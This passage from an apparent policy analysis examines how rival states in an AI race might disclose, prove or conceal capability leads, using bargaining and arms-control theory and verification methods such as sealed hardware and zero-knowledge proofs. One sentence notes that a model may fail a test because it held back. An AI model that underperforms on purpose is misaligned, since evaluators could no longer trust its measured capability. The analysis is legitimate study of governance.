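In this model the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through the logistic formula that defines m, and find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. At a high m, a slight improvement almost guarantees victory, so close rivals drop their precautions. As luck becomes more important, teams gain less by cutting corners and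 quickly become more careful, until at m = 0 no team cuts corners, whatever it knows.

The threshold of 6 is not directly comparable to the monthly values of m used for the AI race, because Emery-Xu and colleagues define m per unit of performance, where one unit is what a state gains by abandoning safety altogether. At m = 6, a state that lowered its safety level from 1 to 0.9 against an equally capable, fully careful rival would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent.

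If m is 0.3 per month, dropping all safety work would have to save a developer 20 months for the race to reach 6. That is more than twice the longest current estimate of the American lead, so public knowledge seems more likely to reduce the danger. If capability doubled every month and converted into odds one for one, m would be about 0.7 per month, and saving nine months would be enough. The conversion is rough because the threshold also depends on μ and enmity, but it suggests that disclosure becomes riskier as AI research speeds up.

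Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with historical cases. The American satellite programme had low priority until Sputnik showed in October 1957 that the Soviet Union was ahead. The United States then hurried to launch its own satellite, and did so four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the model but don't test it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other races.

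They also suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly disclosing the truth about its arsenal. There is some reason to doubt this, since the United States kept building missiles for years after satellites revealed that Khrushchev had been bluffing.

Both models measure how much safety the competitors give up, but neither includes the option of negotiating an end to the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements to future research. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage trust and so make an agreement harder to reach.

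Evidence that the race is close looks bad in these models, but it may help negotiators. In the race with e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader expects only 0.3 from racing and the laggard expects nothing. If a deal would remove the risk of disaster, both would gain from any split that gives the leader between 0.3 and 1. With a lead of 1, the leader expects to win everything safely, so the laggard has nothing to offer it. Evidence of a close race therefore gives both sides the strongest reason to settle, but it is also most dangerous if talks fail. It would be safer to show it to negotiators who already had a draft agreement than to publish it and hope that talks followed.

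### Signing first and measuring later

The two sides could try to keep the benefit of insurance by signing a deal before they see the evidence. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Law Following AI 3* describes such an agreement, in which two leading nations promise, before AGI arrives, not to race and to split the economic gains.

The simplest version fixes the shares when the parties sign. Two countries that agreed on even odds could commit to an equal split and then open their laboratories to each other. By Forethought's formula, neither would prefer to race unless the evidence put its own chance of winning above about 92.5 percent, so the deal could survive evidence that strongly favored one side.

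Overconfident parties would refuse a fixed split, but they might accept shares that depend on what inspectors later find. Suppose both agree that the leader has a 0.95 chance of winning if its lead is long and a 0.5 chance if it is short. The leader is 90 percent sure that the lead is long, and the laggard is 90 percent sure that it is short. The leader estimates its chance of winning at 0.905, and the laggard estimates its own at 0.455. If each loses 0.1 by racing and cares only about its expected share, the leader will accept no less than 0.805 and the laggard no less than 0.355. These add up to 1.16, so no fixed split can satisfy both.

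Now suppose the contract gives the leader 0.95 if the inspectors find a long lead and 0.5 if they find a short one. The leader expects a share of 0.905 and the laggard expects 0.455, each 0.1 more than it expects from a race. Their expected shares add up to 1.36 because each is betting on its own estimate. There is only 1 to divide, so the inspection will disappoint at least one of them.

Neither side would gain by abandoning these terms after the inspection, because both would still save the cost of a race. If the lead proved long, the leader would get 0.95 under the contract and could expect 0.85 from racing, while the laggard would get 0.05 and could expect −0.05. If the lead proved short, each would get 0.5 under the contract and could expect 0.4 from racing.

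The laggard might want better protection than this, such as a guaranteed third of the stake even if the lead is long. Such a guarantee is harder to enforce because, if inspectors found a long lead, the leader would do better by racing than by accepting less than 0.85. The contract would therefore need something to stop the leader from leaving. Shares that follow the balance of power are largely self-enforcing, but they offer the laggard little insurance.

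The inspection itself can create this problem. Suppose that neither side knows whether the leader is strong or weak, and that both are equally likely. Racing would be worth 0.8 to a strong leader and 0.4 to a weak one, or 0.6 on average, so the leader will keep to a deal that gives it 0.7. If an inspection then shows that it is strong, it will leave. *Relational Communication* (2019), an economic theory paper, describes the same effect in a model of long-running relationships. When information becomes public, the parties need a reason to cooperate in every situation it might reveal, rather than only on average.

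The parties would also have to decide in advance how to measure the lead. In the example, the leader's share would jump by 0.45 of everything at stake if a result moved from just below the line between a short and a long lead to just above it. A sliding scale would make each dispute less important. The leader's share might start at 0.5 and rise by 0.05 for each month of lead, up to nine months. But CAISI's data on GLM-5.2 gave a lag of four or six months depending on which tests counted, and on this scale that difference would change the leader's share by a tenth of the stake. Inspectors would therefore have to commit to their tests before seeing any results.

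If the contract based the shares on the lead a year after signing, both sides would spend that year racing to improve the result. Forethought raises a similar concern about agreements that are about to expire. To avoid this, the contract could count only systems that existed on the day of signing. Each side would then have good reason to reveal its hidden models, because they would improve its measured position, whereas in ordinary bargaining a side may gain by hiding them.

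Disputes about m are harder to settle this way, because inspecting existing systems reveals little about whether a lead will compound. The shares would have to depend on later events, such as whether automated research made AI progress three times as fast within a year. A deal that halted frontier research, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, would prevent anyone from finding out. If research continued and did accelerate, the leader might become strong enough to ignore any promise to protect the laggard.

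Forethought considers several ways to enforce such a promise. The two countries could expand in step, each retaliating against the other's small breaches. This would work only if each could see what the other was doing, neither could win through a single breach, and both cared enough about future cooperation. Arms control offers a partial model. American and Soviet negotiators relied on satellites and inspections, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty they also limited defences so that both countries stayed vulnerable. But a country might be able to build up the decisive AI technology in secret.

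The countries could instead give AI systems the power to enforce the terms, even against the country that built them. Each country would then have to verify that the other's system worked that way. They could also jointly build a military force, controlled by AI and strong enough to punish either side. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not, and warns that leaders may find such arrangements too strange to trust.

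One commenter on the forum summary *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, which would also solve the problem of enforcement. Another would prefer that they agree not to build one until there is broad consensus that they can do so safely. This would avoid having to restrain a winner, but each side would still need to be able to detect the other's secret research.

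A more modest option is to sign for a limited period and renegotiate. The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, who did not know how valuable the continent's resources were, provided for a review after 30 years. Under a similar AI deal, a country that was far ahead by the time of the review could demand most of the stake, so the deal would protect the other country only until then. A longer deal would protect that country better, but the parties would have to sign it while the outcome was still uncertain, which would probably be before anyone had tested the AI systems meant to enforce it.

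## Can a capability be proved without giving it away?

Inspectors can measure a lead only if the leader lets them in. A strong leader might do so willingly, because a laggard that believes the leader is strong may offer it more. Once the strongest leaders offer proof, weaker ones may have to do so too.

Suppose the leader is 3, 6, 9 or 12 months ahead and can prove its lead without any disadvantage to itself. The leader knows how far ahead it is, but the laggard considers all four leads equally likely. If the leader always stays silent, the laggard assumes the average, 7.5 months, so a leader with 12 months would rather prove it. The laggard then infers from silence that the lead is at most 9 months and assumes an average of 6, so a leader with 9 months proves its lead too. That lowers the average to 4.5 months, so a leader with 6 months does the same. Only a leader with 3 months has no reason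 to prove its lead, so the laggard can infer a 3-month lead from silence. Economists call this process unravelling and trace it mainly to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

### When silence is not weakness

Leaders in AI do not prove everything they can do. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) sets out the two standard explanations of why unravelling stops short. One is that proof hurts the leader, either because somebody has to verify it or because competitors and regulators will use what they learn. Suppose the lead could be anything from 0 to 12 months, with every value equally likely, and that proving it hurts the leader as much as appearing two months less ahead would. Leaders who are more than four months ahead offer proof. The rest stay silent, and the laggard assumes they are two months ahead, the average for that group. If proof hurt as much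 as appearing six months less ahead, nobody would offer it.

A party may also stay silent because it has no proof to give. In the example with four possible leads, suppose that half of all leaders cannot prove theirs, perhaps because no suitable test exists yet. Leaders with 9 or 12 months still come forward if they can. Those with 3 or 6 months stay silent and pass for leaders who have no proof, so the laggard credits every silent leader with the group's average of 6.5 months.

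Bertomeu and colleagues treat both explanations as cases where only the informed party knows how much disclosure would harm it. If the leader stays silent, the laggard must consider that the leader may be weak, or may be strong and have a lot to lose by proving it. Their evidence comes from company managers' earnings forecasts, which contain a good deal of bad news. Older models, which assume a single known level of harm, predict that managers would disclose only good news, because only good news would justify the harm. They also show that harm from disclosure does not always prevent unravelling. If the worst cases are bad enough and common enough, silence looks so bad that disclosure is worthwhile even when it does a lot of harm.

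Proof also goes out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models parties who hold exact evidence of different ages, and finds that those with fresh evidence pay to certify it while those with old evidence stay silent. The quantity in that model drifts back towards an average, which an AI lead might not do. But a laboratory whose last agreed test is six months old would have a similar reason to stay silent, even if its lead had since grown.

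Unravelling also requires that the leader gain from being believed, and in the earlier bargaining example it did not. A laggard that knew the leader was strong would offer 0.8, exactly what the leader expected from racing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which a party that learned everything would leave the informed party with only its minimum payoff. The informed party then has no particular reason to reveal what it knows. In some outcomes it does worse than if it had no evidence, presumably because the other side can draw unfavourable conclusions from its silence.

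The leader has even less reason to disclose its lead when the laggard has few possible responses. Suppose the laggard will sign a standard treaty whenever it expects the lead to be at least six months. The average lead of 7.5 months is enough, so all four leaders get the signature by saying nothing. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies when a party that can withhold evidence does as well as one that could commit in advance to a rule for reporting it.

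The United States misread Iraq's secrecy, which contributed to the Iraq War of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, draw on research by Gregory Koblentz to argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting his domestic opponents. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate the programmes without learning how he was protected. Openness would have been far more dangerous for Iraq than Washington realised.

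### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman build a general theory of arms control on this conflict. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it does not. Their transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it unattractive. Their security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

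Leaving out discounting, the first requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period and τ is the chance that monitors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. S is what compliance is worth to the state and G is what a successful programme is worth, both compared with its position once the deal has collapsed. The programme costs k. With S at 0.2, G at 0.5 and k at 0.01, monitors must catch at least 31 percent of unfinished programmes if λ is 0.2. If λ is 0.4, they must catch 92 percent. Automated research might raise λ in this way, so inspections that were good enough one year could be far too weak the next.

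The second requirement limits how much inspection is acceptable. Inspectors who could catch 92 percent of secret programmes might also learn how to disable the data centres they visited. If that limit is lower than the level the first requirement demands, no amount of inspection suits both sides. Coe and Vaynman find that when monitoring reveals nothing of military use, a deal is always possible and the monitoring never has to be perfect.

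Governments have worried that inspectors checking an arms agreement would also discover their military weaknesses. In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It feared how France, a friendly country that relied on a British guarantee against German attack, would react. The United States expected to lose more than it gained if inspectors found out how weakly it defended the Philippines. Limits on large warships avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could follow the ships' construction without inspectors.

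The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles shows how a country can prove a fact about its weapons without exposing their design. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. In the second round, it proposed permanent monitoring of a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections, and Soviet policy was changing in many other ways. The sensor therefore doesn't fully explain the agreement, but it did make it possible to check for banned missiles while revealing little else.

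AI has most of the features that Coe and Vaynman associate with a severe conflict. They expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. A developer may train a new model, serve paying customers and run military software in the same data centre. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which want to restrain a technology's military use without losing its civilian use. The nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with this by monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants closely while leaving out military bases. Inspectors could likewise visit only commercial data centres, but the monitored state could then move its secret work to a military base.

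### Which capabilities states reveal

A state can't threaten an enemy with a capability it keeps secret, but some capabilities stop working once the enemy knows about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept them secret for fear that the Soviet Union would build quieter boats. A spy ring betrayed the secret, the Soviets built quieter boats, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

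Green and Long propose that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask whether it has other ways of doing the same thing and whether the adversary could easily counter the capability. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military command. The Soviets could have repaired the weakness fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to hide the programme. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. It had other sources, and the Soviet air defence forces would have needed expensive new codes and procedures to counter the interception. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long likewise conclude that in long peacetime rivalries, states reveal capabilities that they could replace and that the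 other side would struggle to counter.

By these tests, a leader in AI could safely show high scores in mathematics or programming, because a rival that learned of them might work harder but would have nothing to repair. Revealing flaws that the rival hasn't found in its own software would not be safe, because the rival could then fix them. A leader can therefore release evidence of general ability most easily, but it has the most reason to withhold the evidence that would settle whether its lead would give it control.

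A state can also reveal what a weapon can do while concealing technical data about how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* gives American stealth aircraft as an example of deliberate partial disclosure. Green and Long report that the United States let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that stealth worked, while apparently feeding it false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. But a government that mixes truth with falsehoods teaches its rivals to doubt its next disclosure, which matters more if the aim is a treaty than if it is deterrence.

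Secrecy can also leave a government's own negotiators unsure what their side can do. Green and Long describe war games in which officials without the right clearance had to trust that certain weapons existed and would work, which one participant compared to "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with may fail when it is needed. A leader that has never tried its secret plan for disabling a rival's data centres may overestimate its own abilities, and no disclosure could correct that mistake.

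Proof can also help the laggard in the race itself. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a faster one. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and sell a licence, or keep quiet. If it patents, the rival learns that it has fallen behind and may stop searching and rush to finish with the old technology. The rival can then expect to do better without a licence, so it will pay less for one.

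Suppose, with invented numbers, that under concealment the discoverer expects 55 and its rival 30, for a total of 85. A licence would raise the total to 100. If the patent raises what the rival can expect without a licence to 40, the discoverer can charge enough for the licence to keep 60, so it will disclose. If the patent raises that figure to 50, the discoverer would keep only 50, so it stays silent, even though disclosure would leave the two firms with more in total.

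Kim and Poggi find that a very large prize encourages competitors to conceal their discoveries when patents offer little protection against a rival that made the same discovery independently. Races between states for advanced AI fit both conditions, because the prize is enormous and no patent would stop a foreign government from using a training method its own scientists had found.

### Five ways to prove what a model can do

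A public demonstration is the simplest method and the one developers use most. OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts, for instance, revealed that the unreleased model existed and what it could do, but not its weights or how often it had failed. A polished selection of an AI system's best work may also mislead, just as the look of a warship can. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck and looked formidable, while American ships with better technology kept theirs out of sight in the hull.

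Tests by a trusted third party can count the model's failures as well as its successes. The evaluator chooses the questions, runs all of them and passes on only the score. This proves how well the model did under stated conditions, but the evaluator sees its answers and perhaps the model itself. Government institutes have used the method many times, but not to convince a rival power. Coe and Vaynman think that a third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security, because it would report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust that it was honest and free of spies, and the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out.

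Secure hardware might replace some of that trust. Certain processors can seal off part of their memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and can sign a statement of exactly which program they ran. The leader and the laggard would first examine the program that runs the model on the test questions. The leader would then load its encrypted model, and the laggard its encrypted questions. The processor would release only one agreed fact, such as whether the model had solved more than 80 percent of the tasks.

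Cloud companies already sell this kind of protection to customers with sensitive data, so the basic technology works. Hostile states would find it harder to rely on. Security researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors, especially when they had physical access to the hardware, and an intelligence service would try harder. Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer, whose keys make the signed statement believable. China might not accept an American chip as neutral, and the United States would be very unlikely to load its best model onto a Chinese one.

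Such a machine could also help an inventor whose buyer will not pay for an idea unseen, but who would give the idea away by showing it. The buyer's software would examine the idea inside the sealed memory. If it approved, the machine would release the idea and the payment together, and otherwise it would erase everything. A leader could offer a training method to a laggard on the same terms as part of a transfer deal. This would prevent theft, but the difficulty that Kim and Poggi identify would remain, because the laggard would learn from the offer alone that the leader has found something.

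With a cryptographic proof, nobody has to trust a chip or an evaluator. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short string computed from the weights that can't be used to reconstruct them. It then runs the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a model with that fingerprint gave those answers. Anyone can check the certificate without learning the weights. Producing one takes far more computation than running the model, and researchers have mostly worked with models much smaller than frontier models. The certificate also covers only the calculation. If the developer had trained the model on the test questions, the proof would still be valid, but the score would be misleading.

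Fingerprints alone are easy to produce and could help date a lead. A laboratory that proved a theorem in March could publish a fingerprint of the proof that month and the proof itself in September. Readers could then confirm that the laboratory had held the result for six months. But the laboratory would choose which results to date this way, and it would naturally choose those on which it was furthest ahead.

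The fifth method is to inspect computing capacity instead of models. Inspectors would count chips, check where they are and monitor how much work they do. This would reveal the location and size of each data centre, which is useful to anyone planning an attack, but it need not expose a model or a training method. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on this method, but it has had little testing, and no rival powers have opened their AI data centres to each other. Inspections prove less than the other methods about a model's capability, but they can limit what the other side might be hiding.

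### What a test cannot rule out

A model that solves a problem has shown that it can. But a model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the tester gave it poor instructions, or because the developer or the model itself held back. Even an honest test of one model doesn't show whether the developer has a better one. Evidence can therefore establish a minimum for a party's capability, but it can hardly establish a maximum.

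According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling typically fails when the other side does not know how much evidence a party has and the party cannot prove that it has no more. A laggard that shows a mediocre model may have nothing better, or may be holding back a stronger one. This is a small problem for a leader that wants better terms, because it only needs to prove that its capability is above some minimum. But a leader that wants to know whether a secret programme has halved its lead, or whether the laggard has really stopped, needs the laggard to prove that it has nothing more, which is hard to do.

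Iraq faced this kind of demand when it was asked to prove that its weapons programmes had ended, and scholars disagree about whether it could have done so. Coe and Vaynman cite Debs and Monteiro's view that inspections could not prove the absence of such programmes, but reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site at a small fraction of the cost of the war. The Iraq Survey Group established after the invasion that the programmes had ended, although it had free access to an occupied country. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq could have provided proof, but that doing so was too dangerous for the regime.

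For AI, a full count of chips comes closest to such a proof, because nobody can train a large model without them. An H100 running at a realistic pace performs roughly 10²¹ operations a month, so a thousand of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The ban in the draft agreement begins at that level. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million chips, so at present no count could show that China was keeping to the limit.

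A looser claim would be easier to prove. Inspectors who had lost track of 100,000 chips could still rule out a secret training run much above 10²⁶ operations in a month. The limit would weaken over time, since algorithms that improve threefold a year would let the same hidden chips do the work of three times as many chips a year later. Counting chips also wouldn't detect a stolen model that was already fully trained.

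### Evidence in exchange for a commitment

A party that fears how the other side will use its evidence can set conditions on sharing it. In the earlier bargaining example, a strong leader had nothing to gain from evidence alone.

Suppose instead that the laggard commits in advance to giving 0.85 to a leader that proves its strength and 0.4 to any other. The strong leader now gains by showing its evidence. The laggard keeps 0.15 with a strong leader and 0.6 with a weak one. The two are equally likely, so it averages 0.375, compared with the 0.3 it could expect from offering every leader 0.4. Neither kind of leader races, and the weak one does no worse than before.

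DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study bargains of this kind in general. Each party has a device that releases its private information only if the other party's commitments meet certain conditions. They prove that, under some further conditions, the parties can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), describes cases in which conditional disclosure leads to full cooperation but unconditional disclosure does not.

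The devices DiGiovanni and Clifton have in mind are computer programs that can examine one another, so that each can confirm what the other will do before it reveals anything. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that parties may find it impractical to expose their strategies or source code. Governments cannot expose theirs in this way, and a laggard's promise of 0.85 is only as reliable as whatever enforces it. The nearest equivalent for governments would be a sealed server that held both sides' test results and published them only if both had arrived. This would stop one side from collecting the other's evidence and then leaving, as the Soviet Union had reason to fear under the Baruch Plan, but it would not bind either side to particular terms afterwards.

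AI systems that negotiated for their owners might come closer to the theory. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes how such systems might learn of each other's commitments through a channel like a trusted server. He points out that one of them might close the channel on purpose. If Bob plans to commit to a high demand because he expects Alice to see it and give way, she can deter him by refusing to look. Bob can do the same, and both may then end up making incompatible demands. The model leaves out private information for simplicity, so it covers the commitments but not the evidence that would accompany them.

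### Evaluators and talks in place

Domestic testing is much more extensive than testing between rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see models before release and notice if the company was holding back a stronger one, which a visiting tester cannot easily do. That would make it harder for a company to mislead its government or other companies about its position.

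It would do less to convince Beijing, because a Chinese official would have to trust evaluators working inside an American company on systems that no Chinese tester had touched. The government institutes have the same limitation. They can examine many Chinese models closely, but Chinese testers can use the leading American models only as customers, if at all. Coe and Vaynman found a comparable imbalance in the Cold War. American officials thought their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, so they pressed for inspections, and the Soviet Union resisted. In AI, the leader's best models are closed, so the demand for access may come from China.

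The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Talk alone would not settle the size of the lead, but the dialogue could begin with less sensitive matters. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) describes a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Participants proposed crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, joint exercises in attacking models to find their weaknesses, and shared tests. They expected states to resist anything that exposed national capabilities, but noted that safety research is partly separate from performance research, so rivals could share only the safety research.

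Shared tests would be the most useful of these proposals for a later deal, because the two governments could agree on how to measure a lead before either had to disclose its score. Each could test its hidden models privately and, even without seeing the other's score, would know what it measured. The proposals were voluntary and simple to abandon, which made them easier to accept but means they prove little about a government's intentions.

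More intrusive arrangements may have to wait for a change in politics. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that adversaries sometimes reach agreements when a new leader or domestic unrest makes the other side's behaviour harder to predict. States that had relied on informal understandings then sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. Washington and Beijing have good reason to expect deception over AI, so by her account they would need intensive verification. The methods would have to be ready before the opportunity came, and sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs for frontier models are still some way from ready.

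## Would a deal go through if both sides agreed about the lead?

Agreement about the lead would remove mutual optimism, but it would not guarantee a deal. A handoff has to last for years, and the balance of power can shift in that time. According to Powell, a fast enough shift can make every peaceful bargain impossible to keep, even if neither side has secrets from the other.

### When power shifts faster than peace pays

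Powell began with wars that private information does not explain well. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Fearon had observed that after five years of fighting, the two sides usually knew a good deal about each other's strength, yet they kept fighting.

The approach of the Second World War is also hard to explain by private information alone. If secrecy had been the only obstacle, Britain would have met Hitler's demands once it knew what they were. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure of his aims. But after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and this better information brought war closer. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't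 see any way of accommodating him".

Powell's explanation applies when two parties share a benefit that arrives every year and neither can commit to how it will be divided in the future. Either party can also use force to lock in an expected share of all future benefits, but doing so destroys some of them.

Suppose both sides agree that the leader would win a confrontation with probability 0.6 today and 0.9 in a year. A confrontation here means anything that settles who controls advanced AI, from sabotage of data centres to war. Suppose also that a confrontation would destroy a fifth of the benefit.

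| Share of each year's benefit | Today | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Least the leader will accept | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Most that the leader can leave the laggard | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| What the laggard can expect from a confrontation | 0.32 | 0.08 |

A permanent deal that gave the laggard between 0.32 and 0.52 would suit both sides today. But in a year the leader could get 0.72 by force, so it would then leave the laggard no more than 0.28. The laggard can foresee this and does better by acting now, which is worth 0.32 to it.

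If Δ is the rise in the leader's chance and d is the fraction that a confrontation destroys, bargaining fails when

Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what the laggard loses by waiting (0.24 in the example), and the right side is what peace saves (0.2). If the leader's chance rose only to 0.8, the laggard would lose only 0.16 by waiting. The leader could then leave the laggard up to 0.36, and a deal could hold.

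This form of the condition assumes that later years count almost as much as the first. If they count for less, a large payment at the start can help, because the leader cannot take it back. Suppose the leader gives the laggard all of the first year's benefit and 0.28 a year after that. If each year counts 90 percent as much as the one before, this is worth as much to the laggard as 0.352 every year, which is enough to keep it from acting. If each year counts 95 percent as much, the deal is worth only 0.316 a year, and the laggard still prefers to act.

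### A compounding lead is a shift of this kind

In an earlier illustration, accelerating progress raised the capability advantage of a six-month lead from 2.8-fold to 64-fold. If the leader's odds of winning a confrontation equal its capability advantage, its chance of winning rises from 74 to 98 percent. By Powell's condition, patient parties that agreed on these figures could reach a lasting deal only if a confrontation would destroy more than about 20 percent of the stake.

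A laggard that expected capability to keep doubling every four months would see no such shift ahead and have no reason to hurry. If it saw proof that the lead was compounding, it would change its mind about the future as well as the present. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's expectation that the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties". A government that believed this would see little value in a promise the leader was supposed to keep afterwards.

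The danger depends on how the laggard can respond. If a nuclear war would destroy half the stake, the leader's chance would have to rise by more than 1 to satisfy the condition, which is impossible. Sabotage might destroy much less, although neither side could be sure that the conflict would stop there.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They expect policymakers to dismiss a decisive advantage as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. But they think a state might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Evidence that settled the dispute over compounding would therefore also remove one reason to expect states to hold back.

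Talks about a handoff can fail in the same way without any threat of attack, because the deal itself may shift power. Powell applies his condition to bargaining over things that affect later bargaining, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A leader that handed over its systems would lose the bargaining power that had secured its side of the deal. So would a laggard that closed its AI programme in return for a share of the leader's revenue.

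### Can the leader limit its own growth?

The leader in the example also loses when the laggard acts, since a confrontation gives it only 0.48. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state would let a confrontation happen when it could agree to limit its power. States have accepted demilitarised zones and given up weapons programmes to avoid one. He shows that, with complete information, shifts in power never lead to war if countries can negotiate over the sources of their power.

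A cap on training runs or chips could do this for AI. If the cap held the leader's chance at 0.8 next year, the leader could expect at least 0.64 and the laggard could keep at least the 0.32 it needs. Both would do at least as well as in a confrontation. The halt proposed by Scher and colleagues is a bargain of this kind. Agreement that the lead is compounding could therefore give the leader a reason to accept limits, as well as giving the laggard a reason to act.

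Chadefaux says that third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility make such negotiations harder. All three seem likely with AI. A leader that slowed down for one rival might be overtaken by another, and its own companies would have to give up revenue. A developer facing a limit on training could use its chips to run automated researchers instead, and might gain much of the same advantage.

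Forethought discusses an alternative in which each country can disable the other's AI, but only by losing its own as well. The leader would then need a much larger lead to gain from breaking the deal. But both countries would have to keep spending to maintain their threats, and Powell identifies the cost of permanent deterrence as a separate reason for war. Suppose the yearly benefit in the example stayed split 0.6 to 0.4, but each side had to spend 0.15 of the total on keeping its threat credible. The leader would keep 0.45 and the laggard 0.25, and both could expect more from a confrontation.

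A cap also makes secrecy matter again. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro studied a state that chooses whether to arm when a rival might attack to prevent it. If the rival can see the choice, the threat of attack deters a large build-up. If it cannot, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion even when the state is not arming.

In the example, the laggard can keep up to 0.36 next year if the leader respects the cap, but only 0.28 if the leader secretly breaks it. The laggard therefore prefers to act once it thinks a breach is more likely than not. An honest leader that could not prove it was respecting the cap would suffer as much from that suspicion as a dishonest one.

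### How learning can harden a conflict

If private information is the only problem, each event that reveals strength should bring a settlement nearer. In *Information, Commitment, and War*, Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011) modeled private information together with shifting power and found that learning through fighting can prolong a war. As a country grows more confident that its opponent will become unacceptably strong, it raises its war aims, so a settlement can become less likely the longer the war lasts.

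The same thing could happen in the example's AI race. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the leader's lead will compound, raising the leader's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9, and a 70 percent chance that nothing will change. If the laggard waits, the leader can leave it up to 0.28 if the lead compounds and up to 0.52 if it doesn't. That averages about 0.45, well above the 0.32 the laggard could secure by acting. As reports of automated research accumulate, the laggard raises its estimate of the chance that the lead will compound. Once that estimate passes about 83 percent, waiting is worth less than acting.

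If the leader was sure from the start that its lead would compound, each new report brings the laggard closer to the leader's view. But a deal is possible only while they still disagree. Once the laggard is convinced, its remaining objection is that the leader cannot credibly promise to share what it will soon be able to take.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that this objection is worth taking seriously. In randomised experiments and historical cases on the rationalist causes of war, commitment problems had strong effects on conflict, while the effects of private information were less clear. But experimenters can tell participants exactly how power will shift, and nobody can do that for governments in an AI race. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what happens after both sides accept that a lead is compounding than to what happens before.

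*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tests the idea on relations between states. Because the theory concerns what leaders expect, the study uses a statistical model to estimate each state's future power instead of using its current power. Other states were more likely to start a war against a state when its expected chance of winning a future war was higher. The estimates are a proxy for what leaders believed, and a government that never expected a shift in power would not have acted on it.

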